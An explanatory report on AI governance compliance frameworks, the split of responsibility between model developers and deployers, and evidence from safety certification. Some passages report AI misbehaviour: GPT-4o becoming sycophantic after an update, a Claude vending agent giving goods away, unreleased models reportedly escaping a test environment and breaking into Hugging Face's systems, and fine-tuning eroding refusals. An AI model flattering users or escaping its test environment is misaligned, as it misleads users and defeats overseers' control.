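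Krieger and colleagues can't say whether the policies swayed the judges or whether judges who had already decided for the employer cited the policies to justify that decision. The association held after they accounted for judges' politics, and it was stronger among liberal judges, so it can't be due only to conservative judges looking for an excuse.

An AI case could go the same way. Suppose a rejected applicant sues the retailer over its ranking tool, and the retailer presents an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a policy against bias. If the judge defers to these documents without asking whether anyone compared rejection rates between groups, the retailer would get most of the legal benefit without having made the comparison. The Texas defence for firms that "substantially" comply with a framework raises the same problem, since its effect depends on how closely the court examines their compliance.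 The evidence from employment law is only an analogy, though, and the rulings are more than 25 years old.

### Whose risk the firm assesses

Privacy law is a closer parallel, because it relies on the same tools as AI governance and regulates many of the same companies. For *Privacy Law's False Promise*, the legal scholar Waldman (2020) interviewed engineers, privacy staff and executives at firms that sell compliance products. He concluded that training courses, audits and paper trails were taking the place of actual protection. Privacy laws are often vague, so compliance staff decide what the laws mean in practice, and some define the task as reducing risk to the company instead of risk to the people whose data it holds. A company lawyer told him that many privacy risk programmes dealt mainly with fines, lawsuits and damage to reputation.

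If staff at the medical clinic with the night-time chatbot ask how a wrong answer could harm the clinic, the obvious remedy is a disclaimer that patients must accept before they start. If they ask how it could harm a patient, they are more likely to send questions about doses to a nurse. Both remedies count as "risk treatment", and the disclaimer is much cheaper. The impact assessment in ISO/IEC 42001 should guard against considering only the clinic's risks. But Europe's privacy law also requires assessments of risks to individuals, and Waldman warned that a company could treat these as a box to tick.

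Waldman concedes that talking about privacy as a risk to the company is useful, because a possible fine of 4% of global revenue gets executives to take privacy seriously and gives privacy staff a say in decisions. In his later book, *Industry Unbound* (2021), he asks why firms with well-meaning and well-trained privacy staff still treat personal data badly. According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, he found that companies limit what those employees can influence and use their work for the companies' own ends. An interviewer for the privacy training company TeachPrivacy accepted many of his criticisms but still thought privacy programmes were generally good.

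### A stress test of the NIST framework

Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, tried to find where the NIST framework stops having an effect inside an organisation. They had a language model, GPT-5.5, play employees of a simulated consumer lender, and a language model also scored the answers. The results therefore concern the framework's logic as a language model applies it, and do not show how real lenders behave.

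The simulated employees held four positions: a top executive, an executive in charge of a business line, a middle manager and the owner of the AI system. They dealt with two systems. One was a conventional machine-learning model that gives each loan applicant a risk score. The other was a "copilot", a large language model that helps the lender's staff assess applications and write up their reasons. Each employee received the NIST framework and one of three hard cases:

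- a borderline refusal of a loan with a weak justification;
- an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group, with no clear cause or person responsible;
- staff who had drifted from the intended way of working and relied too much on the system.

Four positions, two systems and three cases make 24 combinations. Simons and Broniatowski ran each five times, which gave 120 answers.

Every answer received full marks for understanding the assigned position, turning the framework into suitable local tasks and identifying who was responsible for what. The scorer then judged whether those tasks had "governance value", meaning they helped the organisation notice problems, decide what to do and correct them. To pass, an answer had to connect the local work to other levels of the firm and to someone with the authority to act. Of the 30 answers from each position, all 30 passed for the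 top executive, 18 for the business-line executive, 6 for the middle manager and 3 for the system owner.

On the final test, only 22 of the 120 answers proposed actions that would plausibly make harm less likely or less severe. The scorer also judged "structural fit", or how well the framework suited the system as people actually used it. The table shows how many answers, out of 20, met each test in full.

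| System and hard case | Governance value | Plausible risk reduction | Full structural fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring model, weakly justified refusal | 8 | 6 | 20 |
| Scoring model, disparity in lending | 13 | 8 | 20 |
| Scoring model, drift and overreliance | 6 | 3 | 20 |
| Copilot, weakly justified refusal | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Copilot, disparity in lending | 15 | 4 | 8 |
| Copilot, drift and overreliance | 7 | 0 | 16 |

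The scoring model and the copilot did about equally well on governance value, with 27 and 30 passes out of 60, but on risk reduction the scoring model had 17 passes and the copilot had 5. Simons and Broniatowski attribute the difference to the scoring model's thresholds, validation results and records of overrides, which give a manager who finds a problem something to adjust. A copilot that is called advisory can still shape which facts a loan officer notices and how the officer justifies a refusal, and correcting that means changing how people work. In the drift case, most copilot answers described the system well enough for full structural fit, but none reached plausible risk reduction.

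This result is relevant to businesses that deploy general-purpose models because their tools usually resemble the copilot. If the retailer's service staff use a model to draft replies, the risk depends partly on how quickly they send them, which the model's error rate does not measure.

Some of the findings follow from the design. The scoring rules required an answer to have a connection to authority before it could count as having governance value, so it is unsurprising that the executives, who have authority, did best. The rules also treated risk reduction as a step beyond governance value, so it means little that no answer achieved risk reduction without governance value. The gap between the two systems is more informative, but it rests on one model's answers to 24 prompts and on automated scoring of whether a reduction in risk was plausible. Simons and Broniatowski argue that real firms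 would probably do worse, since the simulated staff knew unusually well who could decide what. That is reasonable, but real employees can also call a colleague or notice things that the prompt left out.

Their explanation of why adoption goes wrong resembles Meyer and Rowan's. Meetings, dashboards and policies are the easiest parts of a framework to put in place and the most visible. Restricting a tool, redesigning work or delaying a launch costs more and is harder to show to outsiders, so a firm can appear to adopt the framework while leaving out the parts that would change anything.

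### What people who work on AI report

Studies of real workplaces offer some support for the critics. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025; "RAI" stands for responsible AI) describes an organisation whose governance team provided templates, training and active coaching. It reports that employees outside that team largely ignored the assessment templates and often did not see why they mattered. One team filled them in afterwards, solely to demonstrate compliance to clients. The governance team seems to have done most of what a framework would require, so poor implementation from above is unlikely to explain why employees ignored the templates.

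*Engaged AI Governance* (2026), a study of teams working through the requirements of the EU AI Act, reports more mixed results. The teams shared the aims behind some requirements. They already met others, such as telling users that they are dealing with AI, and only had to write down what they did. They saw no clear link between a third group of requirements and the quality of the system. Developers said the Act's technical documentation had "negligible" benefits beyond compliance. The duty to produce it falls on providers of high-risk systems, so it would not apply to most deployers.

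The finding about existing practice shows that compliance documents can describe real practices. But if a team already told users about the AI, documenting that practice prevented no additional harm, and anyone who surveyed documented safeguards would wrongly credit the law for it.

*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who work on AI in industry, published between 2019 and August 2025. Awareness had grown, the work had become more professional, and companies had adopted more guidelines, toolkits and documentation. But employees still often lacked training and support from their organisations, and the tools did not fit their particular products. Deng and colleagues want regulators to prioritise substantive accountability over procedural compliance.

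The studies in the review are also weak evidence about harm. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. Interviews can reveal that a team filled in a form after the fact, but they can't show how many customers a different process would have protected.

### When documents lead to action

Many safeguards need a document first. The retailer's inventory of AI tools is one example. The clinic's software also can't pass risky questions to a nurse without a written list of which questions are risky. Meyer and Rowan took no position on whether ceremonial organisations are less effective overall, but they observed that employees who support the official façade also commit themselves to making things work "backstage". A service manager who has told a large client that people check refund promises may start having staff check them, if only to avoid embarrassment.

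A written promise also gives outsiders something to enforce. Waldman notes that most of the privacy cases the US Federal Trade Commission brings are about broken promises, although by its own count the agency averages only about ten privacy cases a year. A firm that ignores a policy it wrote for show can therefore face legal action. Bromley and Powell likewise see growing pressure on organisations to make their practices match their policies.

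Symbolic adoption can become substantive this way, but the details of the policy matter. Krieger and colleagues cite earlier research on US employers which found that agreements with hiring and promotion targets, deadlines and outside accountability increased the number of women and minorities in management, while diversity training and networking programmes did little. For the retailer, the equivalent would be a numerical limit on false refund promises, with someone outside the customer-service team counting them. An annual course on responsible AI looks more like the diversity training, so it may do little.

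The dates of risk assessments would help show whether they lead to action or are only paperwork. If they lead to action, firms should finish them before launch, and some should delay or change a project. If they are paperwork, many will date from after the launch or from the month before an audit, and the system will be the same before and after the assessment. Researchers could also compare the safeguards listed in adopters' documents with the change history of their software. If 20% of the listed safeguards exist in the software after one year and 70% after three, and similar firms without a framework show no such rise, then a framework adopted for show has probably begun to change what firms do. If the figure stays at 20%, the critics are right about those firms.

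That comparison would detect only the gap between policy and practice. To test whether a safeguard in use achieves its purpose, researchers could plant known errors in the refund assistant's answers and count how many the reviewers catch. Or they could track harm over several years, as Angst and colleagues did with data breaches at hospitals that had adopted security measures either symbolically or in earnest.

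## The case that the decisive safeguards lie with model developers

Some people doubt that a business could make its AI system safer even if it tried, because it did not build the model and cannot look inside it. Supporters and critics of compliance frameworks both tend to assume that it could. If a new version of the model starts producing false refund rules, the furniture retailer can work around the fault, but only the developer can remove it. On this view, a law that holds the retailer responsible for the model's risks will mostly lead it to write documents about things it does not control.

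### Who can see and change what

The table shows how control is typically divided among the developer, the software supplier and the retailer.

| | Developer | Software supplier | Retailer (deployer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Chooses and can inspect it | Sees what the developer publishes | Sees what the developer publishes |
| Model behaviour | Trains and tests the model, decides what it should refuse | Steers it with instructions and filters, sometimes retrains it | Can test the answers but not alter the model |
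| Updates | Releases new versions and retires old ones | Can often stay on an older version for a while | May learn of a change only from odd answers |
| Standing instructions | Can write a first layer | Writes a second layer | Can sometimes add a third |
| Connected tools | Decides how the model can call on other software | Builds the connections | Decides what the assistant may do, such as issue refunds |
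| Business data | Sees at most what reaches the model | Connects the databases | Chooses the documents and keeps them up to date |
| Users | Sees at most their messages | May see the conversation logs | Knows the customers and can find out what happened to them |

System prompts are standing instructions that a model receives before a customer types anything. *Position is Power* (2025), a study of bias in these prompts, points out that each organisation in the supply chain can add its own but can't see the others'. If an assistant's supplier instructs it to settle complaints quickly and a retailer instructs it to follow the returns policy, neither company can read the combined text that produces the answer.

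The division changes if the developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The supplier can then run the model on its own computers, keep the same version for as long as it likes and retrain it. The supplier still can't see the training data unless the developer publishes that too.

### Responsible for risks they cannot inspect

Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argued that the outcomes of AI systems increasingly come from several organisations working together, linked by flows of data. Responsibility is spread among them, and each can see only a short way along the chain, a limit the paper calls the "accountability horizon". The retailer knows its supplier and perhaps the developer, but probably not the companies that supplied the training data. A Jotwell review of the paper concluded that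 there is often no single organisation that others can legitimately hold accountable, although most proposed rules assume there is one.

Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, applied this argument to businesses in regulated industries. They were mainly concerned with AI agents, systems that choose their own steps towards a goal and carry them out through other software. Regulators expect a bank to know the risks of its activities and to control them. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a business may not even know that a risk exists:

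- Another company in the chain knows about the risk but keeps the information to itself, most likely for commercial confidentiality. The developer may have found that the model often misreads dates in Dutch, for example, and never told the retailer's supplier.
- The company that created the risk has not noticed it. A developer can't warn anyone about a weakness that its own tests missed.
- The risk comes from a combination of choices by different companies. Suppose the developer trains the model to be agreeable, the supplier tells it to settle complaints quickly, and the retailer connects it to the refund system. Each choice is reasonable, but together they may produce an assistant that pays anyone who complains.

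The argument for moving responsibility to the developer is weak for risks that come from a combination of choices. The combination exists only in the finished assistant, so only the retailer and its supplier can test it. The argument is stronger for risks that the developer knows about and conceals, because the retailer can ask about them but can't force the developer to answer.

Reed and colleagues also point out that responsibility without control can discourage businesses from looking for problems. A firm that monitors its AI closely collects evidence that regulators can use against it, while a firm that monitors little can plead ignorance. Coglianese and Lazer saw the same danger in planning rules that force firms to act on whatever they find. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded Reed and colleagues' research, but their main proposal, to extend each industry's regulation to its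 AI suppliers, would probably add to Microsoft's duties.

In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) similarly criticise the EU's AI Act for relying on businesses further down the chain to manage risks using assurances from those above them. They argue that this fails if the information is late or too general. Those businesses also need the technical means to monitor and override an agent. The makers of the outside tools that agents use, such as payment services, mostly fall outside the Act's main categories.

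Some faults are also cheaper for the developer to fix than for its customers. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of a model reproducing sensitive training data, which its developer can prevent more reliably than each customer can separately. Suppose 10,000 businesses use such a model and each pays €2,000 for a filter. Together they spend €20 million, and some of the filters will be bad. If the developer can retrain the model for €1 million, retraining is the better solution, even when every business has an excellent compliance framework.

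### When one fault reaches every business

Many businesses depend on a few developers. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract relationships between organisations from more than 13,000 news articles, press releases and other public documents. Among 1,204 companies with ties involving AI models, the best-connected 10% accounted for about 85% of the ties. This figure is only a rough guide to dependence, because it measures reported relationships rather than sales and the search started from 36 large model developers. Cen and colleagues think concentration would probably look higher if they could weight companies by revenue.

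Sharing a model doesn't necessarily raise the average number of failures, but it makes them happen together. Suppose 1,000 retailers each have a 1% chance of a serious fault in their assistant in any given week. Write n for the number of retailers and p for the chance of a fault:

| | Separate models, independent faults | One shared model, one shared fault |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of retailers affected per week (np) | 10 | 10 |
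| Variance | np(1 − p) = 9.9 | n²p(1 − p) = 9,900 |
| Standard deviation | About 3 | About 99 |
| Typical pattern | A few failures every week | None in 99 weeks out of 100, then all 1,000 at once |

Each retailer's risk assessment would show a 1% chance in both cases. A framework applied to one business at a time therefore would not reveal the difference, which matters a great deal to a regulator or an insurer.

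When several businesses use the same model, they can also be more likely to all wrongly reject the same person. Suppose a good candidate applies for five jobs, and each employer's screening tool wrongly rejects 10% of good candidates. If the tools make independent mistakes, the chance that all five reject this person is 1 in 100,000. If all five use the same model and it scores the application the same way each time, the chance is 1 in 10.

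In finance, Reed and colleagues warn that agents built on similar models may adopt similar strategies without any agreement between firms and cause sudden market movements. Many firms also depend on the same few cloud and model providers, so an outage at one provider could interrupt services across the industry. The UK government can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the financial system. The supplier must then assess itself every year, test its response to failures and accept an annual review by regulators. If a model developer were designated, these duties would apply to it directly, but only for its services to the financial sector.

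On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the model became noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions two days later to reduce the problem, and on 28 April it began restoring the previous version.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said that several training changes had probably combined to cause the model's sycophancy, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

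A business whose staff used ChatGPT that weekend could not block or reverse the update. It could only have limited the damage, for example by having someone check important advice. But OpenAI sells access to dated versions of its models that don't change after release, and a supplier that had built its product on one of these would have avoided the fault. The episode is good evidence that developers hold the most powerful controls. It is also a reason not to rely on developers alone, since the company with the most information approved an update with a fault that users noticed within days.

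According to news reports that Cen and colleagues collected, unreleased OpenAI models escaped a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers and businesses. No deployer's compliance framework could have prevented this, because no business was using the models yet.

### What developers tell their customers

A business that can't inspect a model needs the developer to describe it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on whether they disclosed 100 items of information about their main models. The average score was about 41. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-model developer Midjourney scored 14 each. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI fell in the middle of the ranking.

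Developers disclosed least about how they made their models. On average, they met 27% of the criteria on training data, computing power and other inputs, compared with 46% on the model and its release and 49% on its use and monitoring. OpenAI and Anthropic each met at most three of the 34 criteria on inputs.

The average had been 58 in 2024, but the fall is hard to interpret. Only nine of the 100 criteria stayed the same, and Wan and colleagues made some of the others stricter. The number of companies that submitted their own reports also fell from 14 to seven. Some companies did become more secretive, though. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

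A developer can score low on the index and still give deployers what they need. The index covers the model's cost and the water used to train it, but neither helps the furniture retailer prevent false refund promises. The retailer would benefit much more from a log of model changes, notice before the developer withdraws a version, and instructions for responsible use. The index covers these too, but the total score doesn't show whether a particular developer provides them. A developer may also privately give large customers information it doesn't publish.

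Published test results are of limited help in choosing a model, because a model that has already seen the questions can score well and still do badly on new ones. None of the 13 developers adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. The retailer would learn more by testing the assistant on a few hundred questions about its returns policy.

### What contracts can and cannot fix

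The retailer could ask for the missing information in its contract with the supplier, and the supplier could ask the developer. Reed and colleagues doubt this will work well, because confidentiality limits what companies will share and a customer must know what to ask for. They also expect suppliers to resist making promises about how an agent will perform, because its actions are hard to predict.

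Contracts also determine who pays. If false refund promises cost the retailer €34,500 in compensation, and its contract limits the supplier's liability to one year's fees of €6,000, the retailer bears at least €28,500 of the loss, even if the fault lies entirely in the model. The supplier's contract with the developer may limit the developer's liability in a similar way. The developer, which is best able to fix the model, would then have little financial reason to do so apart from the risk of losing customers.

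Regulators can strengthen the customer's position. The UK's financial regulator requires firms that outsource important work to ensure that the supplier tells them about developments that could materially affect the service, cooperates with the regulator, and gives access to relevant data and premises. According to Reed and colleagues, these rules led outsourcing companies to offer special terms to financial firms. A bank can therefore say that it isn't allowed to sign without such terms, an argument that isn't available to a business without a comparable rule, such as a furniture retailer.

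Gardhouse and colleagues describe draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026 on AI systems that can serve many purposes. Under the draft, a supplier can't avoid the high-risk rules just by excluding sensitive uses in its terms of service if its other materials show that such uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. That may shift some duties back to suppliers, but it does little for an ordinary customer-service tool.

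### What developers cannot foresee

The main argument against relying on developers is that they can't see much of what makes a particular use risky, such as the fact that a clinic's chatbot answers patients at night. Gardhouse and colleagues want developers to do more, but they accept that developers can't complete risk management for agents alone, because the risks depend on the tools, permissions and surroundings that others add later.

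They illustrate the problem with an experiment by Anthropic, which had its Claude model run a small office vending machine. In the first trial, Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave generous discounts to employees who asked. Anthropic repeated the experiment with better models and oversight, including a second AI agent acting as chief executive, and the results in its own offices improved substantially. But when the same system ran a machine at the *Wall Street Journal*, it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish.

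The developer had run this same task before and still didn't prevent failure at a new site with different people. A spending limit on the machine's account would have reduced the losses whatever the model did. This is one small, informal experiment, but it shows how a simple control applied where a model is used can work without knowledge of how the model was trained.

Reed and colleagues likewise want the business that uses an agent to keep the main responsibility, with suppliers sharing it according to their contribution, knowledge and control. They argue that a policy of reviewing an agent's decisions isn't enough and that the business must use technical means to restrict what the agent can do. The retailer's €50 limit on refunds would be one such restriction.

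Rules for developers also concentrate on different harms. Developers of the most capable models can follow a voluntary European code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that the code always requires them to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks that could affect the EU market or society on a large scale. A false refund promise or a wrong answer about one clinic's opening hours is unlikely to qualify, so a developer could follow the code fully without addressing these everyday harms.

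### Businesses that modify the model

A business can also undo the developer's safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines companies and individuals that modify someone else's model. Its definition of modifying includes retraining the model on new examples (fine-tuning), connecting it to tools and building software around it. The retailer's supplier would count, but a business that uses a finished product unchanged would not.

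Some modifications accidentally weaken a model's safety training. Williams and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data made models less likely to refuse dangerous requests. If the supplier fine-tunes the model on old customer-service conversations to make it sound friendlier, the model may therefore become easier to misuse. The developer's original safety tests would not reveal this, because they covered the version before fine-tuning.

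Modifications can also make a model more capable. In one set of studies that Williams and colleagues describe, most of the techniques raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. A small company can therefore change what a model can do on far less than the developer's budget, and it probably lacks the developer's safety staff.

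Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of real harm from such modifications, partly because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. They also recognise that the companies making the modifications may lack the access needed to find or fix the resulting risks. They expect that governments will need to require the original developers to reduce these risks, for example by restricting some modifications. They would add rules for companies that modify models only where those companies could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This supports having developers act first, while still regulating other companies where necessary.

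### Assigning tasks by information and capability

*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the University of California, Berkeley, adapts the NIST framework mainly for developers of large models. To divide risk-management tasks among organisations in the chain, it proposes that an organisation take on a task if it has enough information and capability to do something useful, or could develop that capability. An organisation should also take on the task if its information, capability or opportunity to develop capability is substantially greater than that of the others.

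In the case of the false refund promise, the developer would work on the model's general tendency to make things up. The supplier would make sure the assistant reads the current returns policy, and the retailer would decide which refunds need a human check. The rule can give the same task to more than one company. If both the developer and the retailer can test for invented refund terms, both should, and neither can skip the tests because the other could run them.

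Under the guide, developers should also consider whether a model could cause correlated failures across many important uses. This fits the rule well, because a developer can compare faults across its customers, each of which sees only its own.

The rule is harder to apply when companies disagree about who is capable of what. The guide is voluntary and each organisation judges its own abilities, so a developer can say it knows too little about retail, and a retailer can say it knows too little about AI. The part about developing a capability limits this excuse, but someone still has to decide how much effort is reasonable. A furniture shop with 30 employees can learn to test its assistant's answers, but it can't reasonably be expected to hire a team to study how the model works internally.

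### How much harm each could prevent

Few people on either side think that only one company in the chain matters. They disagree about how much harm each could prevent at a reasonable cost. Suppose the assistants at a group of retailers make 1,000 harmful errors a year, and researchers could sort them as follows:

| Who could prevent the error at reasonable cost? | Errors |
|---|---|
| Only the developer | 200 |
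| Only the deployer | 300 |
| Either of them | 400 |
| Neither | 100 |

The developer could prevent 600 errors and the deployers 700. Advocates of stricter rules for either group can therefore truthfully say that the group could prevent most of the harm. The two figures add up to more than 1,000 because both include the 400 errors that either group could prevent.

Who should prevent those 400 depends on who can do it more cheaply and who has a reason to. The developer should probably fix a general fault, such as misreading dates, because it can spread the cost over thousands of customers. If the model misunderstands one shop's unusual returns policy, the shop should correct it.

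Researchers could estimate how much harm the developer's and the retailer's work each prevents by running the same customer conversations through an older and a newer model, each with and without a retailer's limits and human checks. The developer's work would matter more if the newer model removed most of the harm without those safeguards, while the retailer's would matter more if the safeguards removed most of it with either model. The answer could differ between a shop and a clinic, and could change as models improve.

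Even if developers can prevent the larger share of errors, a framework for deployers could still be worth requiring. It would have to get businesses to prevent a good part of the 300 errors that only they can prevent, and the harm avoided would have to justify the cost. If the true number of such errors is close to zero, the framework would add little beyond what a better model could achieve.

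## Whether certification reduced harm in workplaces and cybersecurity

ISO/IEC 42001 is three years old, so most evidence on the effects of such certificates comes from fields where certification is older. Workplace safety has the best evidence, because many employers must report injuries by law and insurers pay for them. Cybersecurity is closer to AI in subject, but its data are worse.

Much of the workplace research concerns OHSAS 18001, a safety standard from 1999 that ISO 45001 has replaced. Like ISO/IEC 42001, OHSAS 18001 was a management-system standard, so a dangerous factory could hold the certificate as long as it ran the required processes.

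### Certified sites in the United States

In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined certification records from 1995 to 2016 with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. They estimated that certification reduced injuries and illnesses by 20%, and cases in which the worker had to change jobs or take on restricted duties by 24%.

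The chair of ISO's workplace-safety committee described an earlier draft of the research in *ISO 45001* (2022), a podcast by LRQA, which is a certification body. Ten such bodies had given the researchers the name, address and certification date of every US site they had certified, about 1,300 in all. The injury data came from an annual survey of nearly 230,000 randomly selected workplaces, which private employers must answer by law. Both sets of records covered individual sites. Company-wide figures would have combined certified and uncertified sites, because a company may certify only some of its factories.

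Safer sites were more likely to seek certification, which is a selection effect. In the draft, each additional injury or illness lowered the odds that a site would certify in the next two years by 21%, so a site with three more cases than another had about half the odds (0.79³ ≈ 0.49).

Viswanathan and colleagues used two techniques to separate this from the treatment effect. Propensity score matching estimates how likely each site was to certify, based on known traits such as industry and size, then compares each certified site with uncertified ones that were about equally likely to certify. Difference-in-differences compares how much each group's results changed, rather than their final results. The invented figures below, in injuries per 100 workers, show why this helps.

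| | Before | After | After ÷ before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certified sites | 4.0 | 2.4 | 0.60 |
| Similar uncertified sites | 5.0 | 3.75 | 0.75 |

After certification, the certified sites have 36% fewer injuries than the others, but they were safer to begin with. Their own rate has fallen by 40%, but injuries were falling everywhere. If the certified sites had followed the general trend, their rate would have fallen to 4.0 × 0.75 = 3.0. It fell to 2.4, which is 20% lower, and that is the estimated effect. As a ratio:

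(2.4 ÷ 4.0) ÷ (3.75 ÷ 5.0) = 0.80

The calculation assumes that without certification both groups would have changed at the same rate. Matching makes this more believable, but it can only account for characteristics recorded in the data. If a new factory director who cares about safety replaces the old machines and applies for a certificate in the same year, the calculation counts the effect of the machines as an effect of the certificate.

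Unlike some government inspections, certification was not assigned at random. ISHN's *Study* (2012), a trade magazine article, describes research by Levine, Toffel and Johnson on safety inspections that California's regulator had randomly assigned. Random assignment removes the problem of the new director, because she can't choose whether an inspector comes. The article reports that the inspections improved safety without reducing employment. But a government inspector can impose penalties and a certification auditor can't, so this result is better evidence about enforcement than about certification.

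### Certified firms in Canada

Several Canadian provinces run the Certificate of Recognition programme, which requires firms to set up a safety management system and pass an audit. In *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to...*, Macpherson and McLeod (2026) matched 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 similar uncertified ones and followed them from 2009 to 2020. Their results are ratios like the 0.80 above, where a figure below 1 means injuries fell more at certified firms.

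| Type of injury | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Worker lost time from work | 0.72 | 0.63 to 0.84 |
| High-impact injury | 0.80 | 0.66 to 0.97 |
| No time lost | 1.00 | 0.92 to 1.08 |

The effect came from larger firms, recently certified firms, and construction firms. Small firms and firms outside construction did not benefit. Macpherson and McLeod warn that even the construction result may reflect unmeasured differences between firms.

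IHSA, the association that runs the Ontario certificate, is less careful when it tells employers in its *COR Safer Workplaces Billboard* that certified workplaces are "proven to be 28% safer". The 28% applies only to lost-time injuries, and it averages a benefit in construction with no benefit elsewhere. IHSA also funded the research, according to the trade publication ConstructConnect.

The effect was smaller in a much larger comparison. McLeod and Macpherson (2024), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification*, matched 14,377 certified firms in Alberta with 11,338 uncertified firms from 2000 to 2015. The ratio for lost-time injuries was 0.86 (confidence interval 0.83 to 0.88). The benefit was largest in transport, manufacturing and trade.

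Results were similar in British Columbia. The Institute for Work & Health's *Study finds COR employers have lower rates of serious injuries* describes a comparison of 5,106 certified firms with uncertified ones. OHS Insider's *IWH study finds COR holders lower serious injury rates* reports that certified firms had 12% to 17% lower rates of serious injuries that led to time off work, with the largest differences in forestry and construction. As in Ontario, injuries without lost time were no less common at certified firms.

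The audits seem to detect real differences in safety, but a customer who sees only the certificate does not learn the audit score. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) reports that injury rates also differed between certified companies with higher and lower scores.

### Fewer injuries or fewer recorded injuries

It is odd that certification should prevent only the injuries that keep people off work. Firms may have concentrated on their worst hazards, as a good risk assessment should make them do, or they may have got better at keeping injured workers at work. If a roofer with a sprained wrist answers the telephone for a week instead of staying at home, the lost-time rate falls even though he was still injured.

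Certified employers in British Columbia could get a 10% rebate on their basic insurance payments. McLeod's *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* explains that firms in Alberta could cut their premiums by up to 20% if they brought the cost of claims below a target. Firms could reduce that cost by preventing injuries or by finding light work for injured employees.

The Alberta results suggest that certified firms relabelled some injuries. The province counts an injury as disabling if the worker either misses work or has their duties changed because of it. Disabling injuries fell by only 3% at certified firms relative to uncertified ones, while lost-time injuries fell by 14%.

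The evidence from Ontario is less clear. If certified firms would otherwise have had 100 lost-time claims and 200 claims without lost time, relabelling 28 of the first kind as the second would raise claims without lost time by 14%, which is outside the confidence interval. But if they would have had 400 claims without lost time, the rise would be 7%, which is within the interval. The rate of high-impact injuries, which are probably harder to relabel, fell by 20%.

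The US estimates are the best evidence against this objection. Cases with a job transfer or restriction fell by 24%, and the total number of cases also fell. Transfers and restrictions should have become more common if certified sites had merely moved injured workers to lighter duties.

Sites could still have stopped recording some injuries. David Michaels testified to Congress that the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates its survey captures between 40% and 70% of workplace injuries. This undercount would distort the comparison only if the share of injuries recorded changed. For example, if certified sites went from recording 60% of their injuries to recording 48%, they would show a 20% drop in recorded injuries without preventing any. Certified sites may instead have started recording a larger share, since staff are told to report more under a safety management system. In that case, the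 true benefit is larger than 20%.

### Spain and Iran

Firms sometimes certify because their safety record is bad. Lafuente and Abad (2018), in *Analysis of the relationship between the adoption of the OHSAS 18001...*, studied 149 Spanish firms from 2006 to 2009, 117 of which adopted the standard. Firms with more frequent and more severe accidents were more likely to adopt it. This is the reverse of the American pattern, and it creates a different bias, because a firm that certifies after an unusually bad year would probably have a better next year even without certifying.

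Lafuente and Abad tried to correct for this by modelling the decision to certify. They found that accident rates fell in manufacturing and professional services but not in construction, the only industry in which certification helped in Ontario. They argue that written procedures are hard to reuse on building sites, which change constantly and rely on subcontractors with competing goals, but this does not explain the Ontario result. Their average effect of 13.75 percentage points is larger than the average accident rate in any of the three industries, which ranged from about 6% to 11%, so the direction of the result is more useful than its size.

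A simple comparison of certified and uncertified firms can make certification look either helpful or harmful. *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019) used a government survey of 5,147 Spanish organisations. Certified organisations had 54 minor accidents per 1,000 employees, against 62 at the others, but about 0.6 fatal accidents per 1,000, against 0.05. The higher fatality rate does not establish that certification causes deaths, because deaths are rare enough for a few events to change the average, and most of the difference came from extraction and manufacturing. Certification was also more common in industries with more minor and serious accidents, where firms have more reason to reassure the public.

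Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues conclude that certification and safety are only loosely related, and they suspect that many firms adopted the standard for show. Their data cover a single period, so they can't tell whether accidents fell after firms certified. They also cite how little of the variation in accidents between firms certification explains, but this is a weak argument against the standard, because accidents at a single firm depend so much on chance that even a useful precaution would explain little of the variation.

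The most discouraging result comes from *A study of the effect of OHSAS 18001 on the occupational...* (Ghahramani and Summala, 2017), which compared three certified and three uncertified manufacturers in one Iranian province over 11 years and found no overall effect. Injuries fell at only one of the certified companies, from an average of about 16 per 100 employees to about 5. Certification may not have caused that fall, because the rate had already dropped from 20 to 16 in the two years before certification, and then to 9 in the year the company certified.

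A study this small could easily miss a real benefit. One of the other certified companies averaged between eight and nine injuries a year, so a 20% improvement would have prevented fewer than two a year, which would be hard to detect when the annual count ranged from 3 to 18. Ghahramani and Summala also suspect that some departments did not report injuries, perhaps deliberately after certification.

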